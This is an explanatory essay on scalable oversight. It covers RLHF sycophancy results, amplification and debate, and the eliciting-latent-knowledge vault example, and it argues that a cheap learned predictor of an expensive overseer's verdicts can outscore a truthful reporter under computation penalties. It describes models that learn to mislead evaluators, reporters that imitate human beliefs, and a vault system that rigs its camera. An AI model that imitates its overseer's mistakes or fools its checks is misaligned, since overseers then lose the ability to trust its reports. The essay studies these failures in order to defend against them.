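# Predicting an expensive overseer's verdicts without running its reasoning

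## Expensive overseers and the cost of imitating them

Companies that build large language models train them partly on judgements. The model answers a question, a judge scores the answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The overseer is the person, AI system or combined procedure that does the judging. The verdict is its final output on one question, usually a yes or no or a score.

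Some tasks need no judge because a program can score the result, as in Go. For others, a person can tell a good result from a bad one on sight. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. No single person can take in enough of the evidence to judge a transit plan well, and waiting to see how the plan turns out gives one data point after ten years. Training on tasks like these must rely on the overseer's verdicts alone.

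Training rewards the model for agreeing with the overseer's verdict, so truth matters only so far as the overseer tracks it. When an overseer marks a wrong answer as right, the model earns reward for the wrong answer and would have lost reward for the right one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that raters may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow and may give a high score to a wrong answer that looks convincing. Researchers call the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisors scalable oversight.

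Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using factual questions with a user's mistaken belief attached to each. For every prompt they generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the error scored higher on average. When they sampled several responses and kept the top scorer, agreement with the error rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. It is unclear why raters would produce this bias. They may like to see a user supported, or they may share the user's misconception, but Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

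An older experiment is more directly relevant to overseers who make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF the model was no better at the tasks, but the evaluators' false positive rate (how often they passed a wrong answer) rose 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

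### Amplification trees and debates

If the problem is that a judge is hurried, the obvious remedy is to give the judge more time or divide the work among many judges. Two proposals from 2018 make this idea concrete, and both require a lot of work for each verdict.

In an amplification tree, someone who cannot answer a question directly splits it into subquestions. Other workers, who may be people or copies of an AI model, split those again until the pieces are small enough to judge one at a time. At every level, someone combines the answers and passes the result up. Christiano and colleagues split the choice between two transit designs into usefulness, cost and risks. They divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and construction into finding comparable past projects and working out how this one differs. Combining the answers also takes work, because someone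 has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth.

A tree that splits every question in two and goes twelve levels deep ends in 4,096 small judgements, its leaves. If each leaf takes one unit of computing, one verdict takes 4,096 units, ignoring the computing needed for splitting and combining. Nobody runs the whole tree in the 2018 scheme. In each round, the human expert, H, splits a question once, the current model answers the subquestions, and H combines its answers into one that the model trains on. The model's competence therefore grows by roughly one level at a time. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an "exponentially large team of copies of H".

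Debate is another way to get evidence about the tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. One agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this line of argument to a point the judge can settle and leaves out everything else, such as the season and the case for Hawaii. If both debaters are strong, that single path is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. The scheme relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. Whether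 this holds in a given setting is, according to the paper, an empirical question.

The debaters do most of the work in a debate, as an example in the 2018 paper shows. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many of the whole numbers below 4,096 are prime. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range, and Bob names the half where he thinks she is wrong. They repeat this on the half he names, and after twelve halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. The judge does only a little addition and one primality test. But Bob has to know at every step which half is wrong, and unless he has a shortcut for counting primes, he has to count them. Questions in ordinary language also take more of the judge's time, and people are slow and expensive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) refines the protocol for the same purpose, which is to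 get an accurate training signal on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

Both original proposals already reduce the overseer's work. Christiano and colleagues train a model to imitate the human who splits questions and combines answers. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that the judge would have to read only a fraction of the debates. They also note that after training, the model can give its opening answer without holding the debate.

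### Three reporters and a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, uses an imaginary security system to examine what a model learns when it is trained on such verdicts. The system, called the SmartVault, guards a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for its owners to operate by hand. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people.

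Some action sequences produce a video that shows the diamond in place when it is gone. A thief might put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the old scene. The owners cannot detect the theft from the footage. But the prediction model forecast that footage correctly, which it could hardly have done unless its internal computation represented the theft. In this limited sense, the model "knows" the diamond is gone. To get at this information, the owners attach a reporter, a further part of the model that uses the same internal computation and learns to answer questions in words. They train the reporter on easy cases, where people watching the video can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

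A truthful reporter (the 2021 report's "direct translator") bases its answers on the model's knowledge. If the model internally tracks what occupies each point in space, the reporter locates the diamond and describes its position in the owners' terms, such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". In the rigged-camera case, it answers that the diamond is gone.

A step-by-step simulator ignores most of the information in the model. It takes the predicted video, works through a human viewer's reasoning about it, and reports the viewer's conclusion. When the camera has been rigged, it answers that the diamond is safe, because a viewer would believe that. On the easy training cases its answers match the truthful reporter's exactly, so the training data don't favour either one. If the people who labelled the data made mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces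 those mistakes while the truthful reporter is penalized for its correct answers.

A learned predictor also aims at the viewer's conclusion, but it skips the reasoning. It has learned from the labels that viewers nearly always answer yes when the last frame shows something glittering on the pedestal and the door is shut, so in that case it too answers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues (2021) did not give this reporter a separate name. Their "human simulator" does the best inference it can within the human's picture of the world, which covers anything from a faithful re-enactment of the human's reasoning to a fairly rough guess.

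When the overseer is a single person watching a video, the difference between a simulator and a predictor hardly matters, because simulating a few seconds of human inference takes little computation. It matters a great deal when the overseer is the 4,096-leaf tree. A step-by-step simulator has to reproduce all 4,096 leaf judgements for every question, while a learned predictor might rely only on the tree's tendency to favour whichever transit design is cheaper to build and has fewer transfers. The computation a truthful reporter needs has no fixed relation to the size of the tree. It may need only a quick lookup, or a good deal more if the model's internal picture is very large and a plain human notion like "the diamond is in the room" depends on much of it. A computation penalty, meaning a training term that grows with the computation a reporter uses per question, would therefore be large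 for the simulator and small for the predictor.

In the vault example, the overseer's belief can also be settled before the truth is. A robber might first rig the camera, then steal the diamond only if he can do it unseen. When he rigs the camera, it is still uncertain whether he will steal the diamond, but the owners are already certain to believe it is safe. A reporter could save time by answering at that point, and it would agree with the owners every time. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) requires any solution to handle cases like this, in which a model may be able to predict a person's mistaken belief before it has the true answer, even if the person has AI assistance.

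### Paying for the reasoning once

A learned predictor amortizes the overseer's reasoning, which means that computation done once, in training, lets it produce each later answer with little computation. The term in this sense comes from work on probabilistic inference. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, did computation upfront so that they could quickly answer a wide range of later queries about the same statistical model. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, found signs that people also reuse computation, since they answered a complex question faster when they had already worked out part of it.

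Training a predictor saves computation only if it then answers enough questions. Suppose a developer runs the tree on 10,000 questions and keeps the verdicts as labels. This takes 10,000 × 4,096 units, or about 41 million, and training a predictor on the labels takes another 2 million. The predictor then uses 10 units per answer instead of the tree's 4,096, a saving of 4,086. It makes up for the labels and training after 42.96 million ÷ 4,086, or about 10,500 answers. After 100,000 answers, the tree would have used about 410 million units, compared with about 44 million for the predictor, including labels and training.

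In general, if each overseer verdict takes C units, training takes T units and each predictor answer takes c units, then a predictor trained on n labels breaks even after (n × C + T) ÷ (C − c) answers. The labels account for 95% of the upfront total here. An error in estimating c has little effect on the result, because c is so small next to the 4,096 units each overseer verdict takes. If c were 100 instead of 10, break-even would move only from about 10,500 to about 10,750 answers.

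A developer who trains a model on the tree's verdicts has to generate those labels anyway, because they are the training signal. The predictor then adds only the 2 million units of its own training, and it saves that much after 2 million ÷ 4,086, or about 490 answers. This calculation is the more realistic one for the proposals above, and 490 answers is very few for a deployed model.

This calculation leaves out accuracy. A predictor that matches the tree on 99 questions in 100 is well worth using for the compute it saves, but one that does no better than a coin flip is useless however little compute it takes. The amortization gap is the accuracy a developer loses by replacing the full procedure with a learned predictor, and comparing the figures of 2 million and 10 units assumes that this gap is tolerable.

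Making the tree bigger barely changes the break-even point, because it increases both the computing needed for each label and the computing saved on each later answer. With twenty levels, or 1,048,576 leaves, and the other figures held fixed, break-even comes after about 10,002 answers if the labels are counted, which is slightly sooner than before. If the labels already exist, it comes after two. These figures hold only if 10,000 labels and 10 units of computing are still enough to predict the verdict of a tree 256 times as large.

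## The argument that an overseer's cost protects it

The heavy computation that tempts a developer to train a predictor of the overseer's verdicts might also protect the overseer. If imitating the overseer's reasoning takes a lot of computation and reporting what the model knows takes little, a developer who penalizes reporters for computation should end up with a truthful one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu arrived at this idea in their 2021 report after trying to solve the vault problem with better labels. Better labels didn't solve it, but each improvement increased the computation needed to imitate the overseer.

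### Better labels and better imitators

In the simplest version of the vault problem, one person watches the footage and writes the labels, and a step-by-step simulator of that person fits the labels perfectly. Suppose instead that a trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the result herself. The camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer happens to check 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer, so the labels favour a truthful reporter.

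This advantage disappears if the reporter copies a more thorough person. Christiano and colleagues describe a person's understanding as a Bayes net, a network of facts and the probabilities that link them. Their improved simulator does the best inference it can within that network, including checking for all hundred flaws. If the model correctly forecast clean footage, it must have worked out what flaw 9 does to the camera, so the reporter should find the flaw too. This simulator still fails on tampering that involves ideas people don't have, such as an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through some unknown property of transistors. But the training data contain no such attacks, because no human operator could plan one.

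People can also learn more about the world from AI assistants trained by debate or amplification, which might do research and explain the results. An operator who had learned from them could plan break-ins that an unaided person would never detect. But a developer has only so much computation to spend on this. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training a system that can explain to people why they fold that way, and the vault model may pick up knowledge that the assistants could teach only with a great deal more computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the original model. Within that limit, a reporter can still fit the labels by doing the best inference it can within the best picture of the world that people and their assistants managed to build.

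So better labels always make a better-informed imitator possible. But that imitator also has more work to do, because by this stage it has to reproduce the conclusions of a person working with a team of AI assistants.

### Charging for computing

The training answers can't separate the simulator from the truthful reporter, so training has to select on some other property. One possibility is to penalize complexity, the amount of information needed to specify the reporter. A simulator has to contain a description of how people understand the world. A truthful reporter needs only a kind of dictionary that links the model's internal variables to human ideas such as "diamond" and "room". The dictionary grows with the model's internal picture and the description of people doesn't, so even if the dictionary is shorter at first, it may be longer for a large enough model.

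The computation penalty relies on a similar comparison and has a similar problem, because a truthful reporter that can quickly look up an answer in a smaller model may need a long search in one with ten trillion internal variables. If the simulator's computation stayed fixed, the truthful reporter would need more computation than the simulator once the model was large enough.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the amount of computing the simulator uses isn't fixed. Exact inference in a realistic picture of the world takes more computing than anyone has, so the simulator does as much inference as the available computing allows, and its answers improve when it does more. The truthful reporter has an advantage because it can reuse the extensive inference the model has already done to forecast the footage. As models grow, there is more of this inference to reuse.

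This reply fails if the training questions are easy enough for a simulator to do exact inference on them. The simulator would then use a constant amount of compute again, and with a large enough model the truthful reporter would need more. Some problems, such as those involving encrypted text, would be too hard for a simulator, but they may also be too hard for the truthful reporter. The developer would need questions that are hard only for the simulator. Christiano and colleagues add the condition that "there aren't other changes to the human simulator that would save even more time". They were more hopeful about this counterexample than about their earlier ones, and suggested that a clever choice of training questions might overcome it.

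In a comment on the report's announcement, a reader pointed out that the AI assistants' budget should grow with the model, so the person they assist would know more and an imitator of that person would have to become more complex. Christiano agreed that this applied to complexity as well as computing, but gave two reasons for concentrating on computing. The best human understanding may have a limit to its complexity, whereas a source of computational difficulty might keep growing. The assistants would also probably share parameters with the model, so they might add little complexity that the model didn't already contain.

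He also thought developers could use a great deal of computation on each label, because ruling out bad reporters doesn't take many high-quality labels. This would allow "giant ratios between our compute and the compute of the model". For instance, 41 million units are enough for 10,000 verdicts from the 4,096-leaf tree or 39 from the tree with 1,048,576 leaves. The number of labels needed is uncertain. In the 2021 report, he and his co-authors thought a truthful reporter might need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where its dictionary is complicated, and one of their examples involves a billion labels. Producing that many would take about 4 trillion units even with the smaller tree.

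A developer can also make imitation harder by running the model on many different inputs and comparing the reporter's answers to find patterns that don't make sense. In two nearly identical break-ins, for example, a reporter might describe tampering only in the one where a person could have seen it. To pass such checks, an imitator may have to consider many inputs besides the current one, and answering truthfully might then be easiest.

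But the imitator only has to satisfy the checks that people can apply. To disguise the pattern, it needs information about the direction in which the human picture of the world is wrong, and getting this by running the full model on several inputs would take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a much smaller model might be enough. If the human picture has size N and the vault model has size a trillion times N, a model of size 2N could reveal many of the human errors, and the imitator could run it many times with negligible extra computation. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the truthful reporter a large advantage.

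### What the defence has to assume

All of these measures increase the computation needed to reach a verdict by the overseer's own method. This protects the truthful reporter only if agreeing with the verdict requires running that method or one that takes about as much computation. The amount of computation the overseer uses doesn't establish this. The 4,096 units are an upper bound on the computation needed to know the tree's verdict, because anyone who uses that much can run the tree. The defence needs a lower bound showing that no reporter can use much less and still agree nearly all the time.

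Christiano and colleagues came close to this problem when they considered a stricter penalty that also counts the parts of the model's own computation that the reporter uses. Under that penalty, a reporter does best to stop when more computing would improve its answer by less than it adds to the penalty. They note that the reporter might use a faster, less accurate simulation and answer from it whenever confidence is high enough. In their example of how this goes wrong, a robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. A learned predictor takes the same shortcut much further, since it can skip the simulation on every question.

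The computation penalty has little effect on such a predictor, because the penalty applies to the computation used on each question, and most of the predictor's computation happened earlier, in training. Its weights, the numbers that determine a network's output, now store what it learned about the overseer's verdicts.

Suppose training minimizes the disagreement rate plus 0.0001 for every unit of computing the reporter uses per question. The overseer is the 4,096-leaf tree, and it gives the wrong verdict on 3% of questions. The truthful reporter is always right and uses 200 units per question. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real overseer.

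| Reporter | Disagreement rate | Units per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step simulator | 0% | 4,096 | 0.410 |
| Truthful reporter | 3% | 200 | 0.050 |
| Learned predictor, less accurate | 6% | 10 | 0.061 |
| Learned predictor, more accurate | 2% | 10 | 0.021 |

The penalty rules out the simulator by a wide margin. The predictor loses to the truthful reporter at 6% disagreement and beats it easily at 2%. Its computing adds only 0.001 to its score, so it beats the truthful reporter whenever its disagreement rate is below 0.050 − 0.001, or 4.9%. Under these assumptions, whether training produces the truthful reporter or the predictor depends on how well 10 units of computing can predict the tree, not on how much computing the tree uses.

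Making the tree larger doesn't change this. With 1,048,576 leaves the simulator's score rises to about 105, but the other scores stay the same unless the larger tree's verdicts are also harder to predict. Collecting fewer labels to free up compute for the larger tree makes it harder to reliably reveal a small disagreement rate. With only 39 labels, a predictor that disagrees on 2% of questions has about a 45% chance of matching all of them, and the truthful reporter, which disagrees on 3%, has about a 30% chance. But 39 labels also give a predictor very little to learn from. Christiano's giant ratios would help most if the model had no other source of information about how the overseer judges, such as the verdicts of smaller trees or a general knowledge of how people reason.

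Raising the penalty worsens this truthful reporter's score. At 0.001 per unit it scores 0.23, which is worse than the 0.21 of a predictor that disagrees with the tree on one question in five. Lowering the penalty helps a little, but below about 0.0000077 per unit the simulator scores better than the truthful reporter. Even at that point, the predictor scores better than the truthful reporter if it disagrees with the tree on less than about 3.1% of questions. If the tree never made a mistake, the truthful reporter would score 0.020 at the original penalty, and the predictor would still score better at any disagreement rate below 1.9%.

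The outcome is different if the truthful reporter uses less computation than the predictor. Suppose it needs only 5 units because the model already stores the answer in a convenient form. At the original penalty it scores 0.0305, and the predictor must disagree with the tree on fewer than 2.95% of questions to beat it. Raising the penalty above 0.006 per unit lets the truthful reporter beat even a 10-unit predictor that always agrees with the tree. But a developer can't raise the penalty indefinitely. If the tree answers yes to 90% of questions, a reporter that always answers yes and does almost no computing scores 0.10, and it beats the truthful reporter when the penalty is above 0.014 per unit.

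The defence is therefore much stronger when reading off the truth takes little computation, as it may for small models. A 5-unit truthful reporter seems unlikely for the very large models at issue in the 2021 report.

A developer could also add a penalty for training. In the earlier example, training the predictor took 2 million units, or 200 for each of the 10,000 training questions, which adds 0.02 to its score. The more accurate predictor would then score 0.041, still better (lower) than the truthful reporter's 0.050, even with no penalty added for the truthful reporter's own training. Spreading the penalty over more questions would make it smaller.

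### Lookup tables, caching and circuit size

The computation penalty is a type of speed prior. A prior here is a preference among possible programs that is set before any data come in, and training then selects the most preferred program that fits the data. A speed prior favors programs that use little computing, which a developer can measure in several ways, such as the average number of steps per question or the largest number on any question. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, gives arguments for and against speed priors, with a reply to each.

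His main objection is that a strong enough preference for speed leads to a lookup table, since the fastest way to reproduce 10,000 verdicts is often to store them. Such a table is useless on a new question, so the developer has to add a preference for simple programs, which penalizes storing a long list of answers. But this brings back the problem with penalizing complexity. A truthful reporter may be much more complicated than an imitator of people, and the penalty could outweigh whatever the reporter saves in computing. Hubinger had found many additional terms that helped truthful reporters more than imitators, but none that worked without a simplicity term.

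A reader objected that lookup tables aren't always fastest. Finding one entry among n takes roughly log n sequential steps, or about 14 for 10,000 verdicts, so a truthful reporter that needed fewer steps would be faster. A reply in the discussion said that the intended reporter would surely need more steps than this on any realistic task. Another suggestion was to count the time signals take to travel along wires, which would make very large tables slow because their entries take up space. This would discourage storing every verdict, but it would have little effect on a predictor that stores a few general rules.

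Caching, or storing a result to reuse it, weakens speed penalties in a similar way. Hubinger raises this point about deceptive models, which behave well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model might seem slower than an honest one because it must also work out that good behaviour serves its purposes. But if it can store that conclusion, it only has to look it up later. A learned predictor can likewise look up a stored conclusion about what the overseer tends to approve.

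Speed penalties can also produce programs that work only on questions like those in training. Hubinger imagines a model of balls bouncing in a box, trained on cases where most balls hit only their near neighbours. The fastest program checks only for nearby collisions, and it fails once the balls mix. A reporter that learned which features usually settle a tree's verdict could fail in the same way on an unusual question. Hubinger records the reply that more varied training data would help, since a program that ignored distant collisions would make mistakes on data that included them. A developer therefore needs to train the reporter on questions where the obvious shortcuts give the wrong verdict.

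Hubinger thinks penalizing circuit size is the best response to several of these problems. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, each of which does one tiny operation, and its size is the total number of gates. Storing information takes gates, so a large lookup table needs a large circuit even if only a small part of it matters for any one question. The number of gates is, in his words, "a type of description length", so a penalty on it penalizes both stored knowledge and computation. The developer also doesn't have to choose how to weigh speed against simplicity. Hubinger couldn't say why the balance set by circuit size would be the right one for picking a truthful reporter, but he had no strong reason to think it would be wrong.

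There is evidence that penalizing size may hurt performance. As neural networks get larger, their accuracy on new data often improves, then worsens around the size at which they can just fit their training data, then improves again. This pattern is known as double descent. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data would therefore tend to pick one that does poorly on new data. Hubinger suggests penalizing depth instead, meaning the number of steps that must happen in sequence, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. For expensive overseers, this gives up the advantage of penalizing circuit size. A wide, shallow network can store a great deal and still answer in a few steps, so a depth penalty would barely affect a learned predictor.

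Penalising circuit size would affect the predictor, though perhaps not enough to remove its lead. If the score in the example above penalised circuit size instead of computing per question, and the truthful reporter's circuit was still 200 units, the predictor with 2% disagreement would score better until its own circuit reached 300 units. A table of verdicts grows with the number of questions and would eventually exceed that limit, but a few rules about which transit designs the tree favours take up far less room. The penalty would apply to storing those rules, but not to the computing that training used to find them.

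## Why a verdict can be cheaper to predict than to reach

A few stored rules can replace thousands of judgements only if the verdict depends on those judgements in a simple way, and often it does. Each of the 4,096 leaves gives a yes or a no, so there are 2^4,096 possible sets of leaf answers but only two possible verdicts, and a learned predictor only has to get the verdict right. Most differences between deliberations don't change the verdict. For example, two deliberations could disagree about tunnelling costs, passenger numbers and noise and still pick the same transit design.

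New questions also tend to resemble earlier ones. Suppose a city has put 500 pairs of designs to the tree, and it chose the one with the lower construction cost 460 times. Always choosing the cheaper design disagrees with the tree on 8% of these questions and takes one comparison. Suppose also that in 30 of the 40 exceptions the cheaper design made passengers change trains more often, and that the tree never chose a cheaper design with this fault. Adding a second rule that rejects the cheaper design in such cases cuts disagreement to 2%. Disagreement would probably be higher on new questions, since the rules came from these 500.

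Parts of the tree also repeat from one question to the next. The price of tunnelling through the local clay, drivers' wages and the value of a shorter wait are the same for every design in the city. If 3,900 of the leaves concern matters like these, a simulator can work them out once, store the answers, and judge only the remaining 196 leaves for each new design, while still agreeing with the tree every time. Ignoring the computing for lookups, it scores about 0.020 under the earlier penalty of 0.0001 per unit, against 0.050 for the truthful reporter, so in this case the penalty does not rule out even a faithful simulator.

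### The robber who rigs the camera first

Sometimes the verdict is certain long before the overseer has finished. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found an example in 2021 with their stricter penalty, which also counts the model's own computation that a reporter relies on. Suppose the vault model works out events roughly in the order they happen. In their example, a robber tampers with the camera, perhaps by putting up a fake screen, and takes the diamond. Long after he has gone, the screen rips in full view. A truthful reporter can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the model has worked out the theft. A step-by-step simulator needs the rest of the video, because what viewers believe depends on whether the screen rips before the end. The truthful reporter therefore gets a smaller penalty.

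A model can sometimes predict the overseer's verdict before it works out the truth. For example, a robber might rig the camera before he knows whether he can steal the diamond unseen. If he is skilled enough to leave no clue, the model can already tell that the owners will believe the diamond is safe, whether he steals it or leaves it alone. A reporter that predicts the owners' belief can answer "safe" at that point, while a truthful reporter has to wait until the model has worked out what the robber does.

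Training could produce the bad reporter by favouring a looser rule for when to stop computing. In a very large model, each further intermediate result takes so much computation that it is worth searching hard for an argument that the answer is already clear. The developer wants the reporter to stop when it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room. A looser rule would also let it stop on an argument that people will believe the diamond is there. This rule never stops later than the strict one, and it gives the same answers on training questions, where people's beliefs are correct. If it ever stops earlier during training, the penalty on computation favours it. A reporter could save still more computation by answering "in the room" once people are very unlikely to become very confident that the diamond is gone.

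The vault system itself, rather than a thief, might do the tampering. It searches for action sequences with good predicted results, and it might choose one that rigs the camera in this way because no other kind of tampering gets the reporter to answer "safe".

The shortcut works because the owners' belief depends on less than the truth does. Nothing the robber does after rigging the camera can change that belief. The same could happen with an overseer that uses much more compute. If an amplification tree judges a transit plan from a fixed file of documents, its verdict depends only on the file, however many leaves the tree has. A reporter that finds a decisive but false cost estimate in the file can predict the verdict without working out the plan's actual cost.

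The 2021 report also says that a model would probably use heuristics to predict features of possible futures "without considering them in detail", and would predict people's statements about those futures in the same way. This appears in a note to an appendix on choosing between futures, which explains that talk of a model considering every future is shorthand. Christiano and colleagues thought a careful analysis of such prediction seemed important but left it outside the appendix. A learned predictor works in this way too, although the note isn't about the computation penalty.

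### Three ways to combine 4,096 leaves

How much of the tree a reporter has to run depends on how the tree combines its leaves. Suppose the verdict is the majority vote of the leaves, and 70% of them agree. A reporter that reads 25 leaves at random and goes with their majority gets the verdict wrong about 1.7% of the time, even if the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. If only 52% agree in a tree of 4,096 leaves, a split of 2,130 to 1,966, the reporter needs to read about 1,600 leaves to bring the error down to 2%.

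The levels of a game tree alternate between AND nodes, which are yes only if both of their subquestions are yes, and OR nodes, which are yes if at least one is. For example, a transit design might pass only if it is both affordable and safe (AND), and count as safe if either the existing inspections or a new scheme would cover it (OR). One no settles an AND node and one yes settles an OR node, so a reporter can often skip the other subquestion.

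Ali Khan and Neininger (2004), in *Probabilistic Analysis for Randomized Game Tree Evaluation*, study a method that Snir proposed in 1985. At each node, the method picks one of the two subquestions at random and evaluates it, then evaluates the other only if the first didn't settle the node. For example, a tree might have an AND node at the top, two OR nodes below it, and one yes leaf and one no leaf under each OR node. Both OR nodes are yes, so the method has to evaluate both. At each one, it is equally likely to read the yes leaf first and stop or to read both leaves, so it reads an average of 1.5 leaves per OR node, or 3 of the 4 leaves in total.

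The savings grow in deeper trees. On the arrangement of n leaves that makes the method read the most, the average number it reads grows like n^0.753. For 4,096 leaves this gives roughly 530, and the exact formula in Ali Khan and Neininger, which includes the constants, gives 585. Saks and Wigderson (1986), in *Probabilistic Boolean Decision Trees and the Complexity of Evaluating Game Trees*, proved that no randomized method can achieve slower growth on its worst arrangement. According to Magniez, Nayak and colleagues, in *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority*, Santha later extended this lower bound to methods that sometimes make mistakes. For any method that makes no random choices, some arrangement forces it to read all 4,096 leaves.

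Polling the leaves would be useless on these worst arrangements, because the verdict depends almost entirely on where the yes leaves are. Ali Khan and Neininger build the arrangements two levels at a time, replacing each no leaf with four leaves (no, no, no, yes) and each yes leaf with four others (no, yes, no, yes). After twelve levels, a tree whose verdict is yes has 1,366 yes leaves, and one whose verdict is no has 1,365.

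A tree can also take a majority at every node instead of one vote over all the leaves. With three subquestions per node and eight levels, it has 6,561 leaves. Bounds proved by Magniez and colleagues imply that, on average in the worst case, a method that is always right must read at least about 1,526 leaves, and their own method reads at most about 2,445.

Typical trees can be far easier to predict than the worst ones. The standard analysis of game-solving methods gives every leaf an independent random value. Pearl proved that the value at the top of such a tree approaches a single fixed value as the tree gets deeper (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2025, *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*). In a tree with twelve levels, the verdict is yes 99.92% of the time if each leaf has a 50% chance of being yes, and 0.09% of the time if each has a 30% chance. In both cases, a reporter that always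 gives the more likely answer disagrees with the tree on fewer than one question in a thousand without reading any leaves. The verdict stays uncertain only when each leaf's chance of being yes is close to 38%.

Boige and colleagues consider it a flaw that the standard analysis treats leaves as independent, because in a real game a strong position usually has many wins below it. They instead build trees from the top down. They choose the value at the top, give one randomly chosen child the value that makes its parent's value correct, draw the other children from a fixed distribution, and repeat at each level. Changing the distribution changes how hard the tree is to solve. For a binary tree with twelve levels, their growth rates imply that solving it takes about 64 leaf evaluations for the easiest trees and about 530 for the hardest, ignoring constants.

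Sixty-four is also the smallest number of leaves that can prove a verdict in this tree, because a proof needs both branches at six of the levels and one branch at the other six. Game-playing networks learn which moves are worth examining, and a reporter that had similarly learned where the decisive leaves usually are might need to read few others.

Now suppose the verdict is yes if the number of yes leaves is odd and no if it is even, a rule known as parity. If each leaf is equally likely to be yes or no, a reporter that has read 4,095 leaves still has a 50% chance of guessing the verdict. Even a predictor that gets each leaf wrong only once in 10,000 times, independently of the others, would get the verdict right only about 72% of the time. By contrast, in the majority tree with 70% agreement, a predictor that gets one leaf in ten wrong would almost never get the verdict wrong.

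The parity verdict is also a single yes or no, so a short verdict isn't always easy to predict. But people rarely combine judgements by parity. The closest equivalent might be a long chain of rebuttals, each reversing the conclusion so far. Some cryptographic functions are also hard to predict, even for someone who can read the whole input.

### From reading leaves to remembering cases

A reporter that samples leaves still runs part of the overseer's process. For each leaf it samples from the 25 in the majority tree, it has to make a small judgement on that leaf's evidence, as the overseer would. A learned predictor can skip these judgements. It might look only at the two designs' construction costs and the number of transfers, because those were enough to tell which design won in past cases.

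A developer can trust the sampler's error rate on a wider range of questions than the predictor's. The sampler's 1.7% follows from the random choice of leaves, so it holds for any question whose leaves split 70 to 30, even if the city has never considered such a design. The predictor's 2% holds only for questions like those it learned from. If a flood leads the tree to start rejecting cheap designs with low-lying tunnels, the sampler's verdicts will change too, but the predictor will keep choosing those designs until it has new labels.

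The lower bound of Saks and Wigderson applies to methods that must handle every possible arrangement of leaves and learn about the arrangement only by reading them, so it doesn't limit a learned predictor in the same way. A predictor can use the wording of the question, and training penalizes it only for mistakes on the questions it gets. It can also use past cases to decide which leaves to read. If twelve leaves about construction cost have together matched the verdict in 98% of past cases, reading those twelve might be better than reading 25 at random.

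### Coarse questions about cellular automata

Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after a million steps is to run all million steps or do an equivalent computation. His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible update rules, and he hypothesized that most of those with complex-looking behaviour are irreducible.

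Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether such systems become predictable when an observer ignores the details. They replaced each block of N neighbouring cells with a single symbol, then looked for a second automaton that could take one step on these symbols and exactly match N steps of the original, translated the same way, for every starting row. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules.

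Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1 on the previous step. Thirty steps of rule 146 correspond to ten steps of rule 128, so a block will be all 1s after thirty steps only if the 21 blocks centred on it, or 63 cells, are all 1s at the start. A single 0 among those cells shows that the block won't be all 1s. Predicting every cell after thirty steps may still require running rule 146 in full.

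The details that this translation drops still affect the original system. Two starting rows with the same blocks can lead to rows whose individual cells differ more and more, yet the blocks of the two rows match at every step. Two deliberations could likewise differ at almost every leaf and reach the same verdict.

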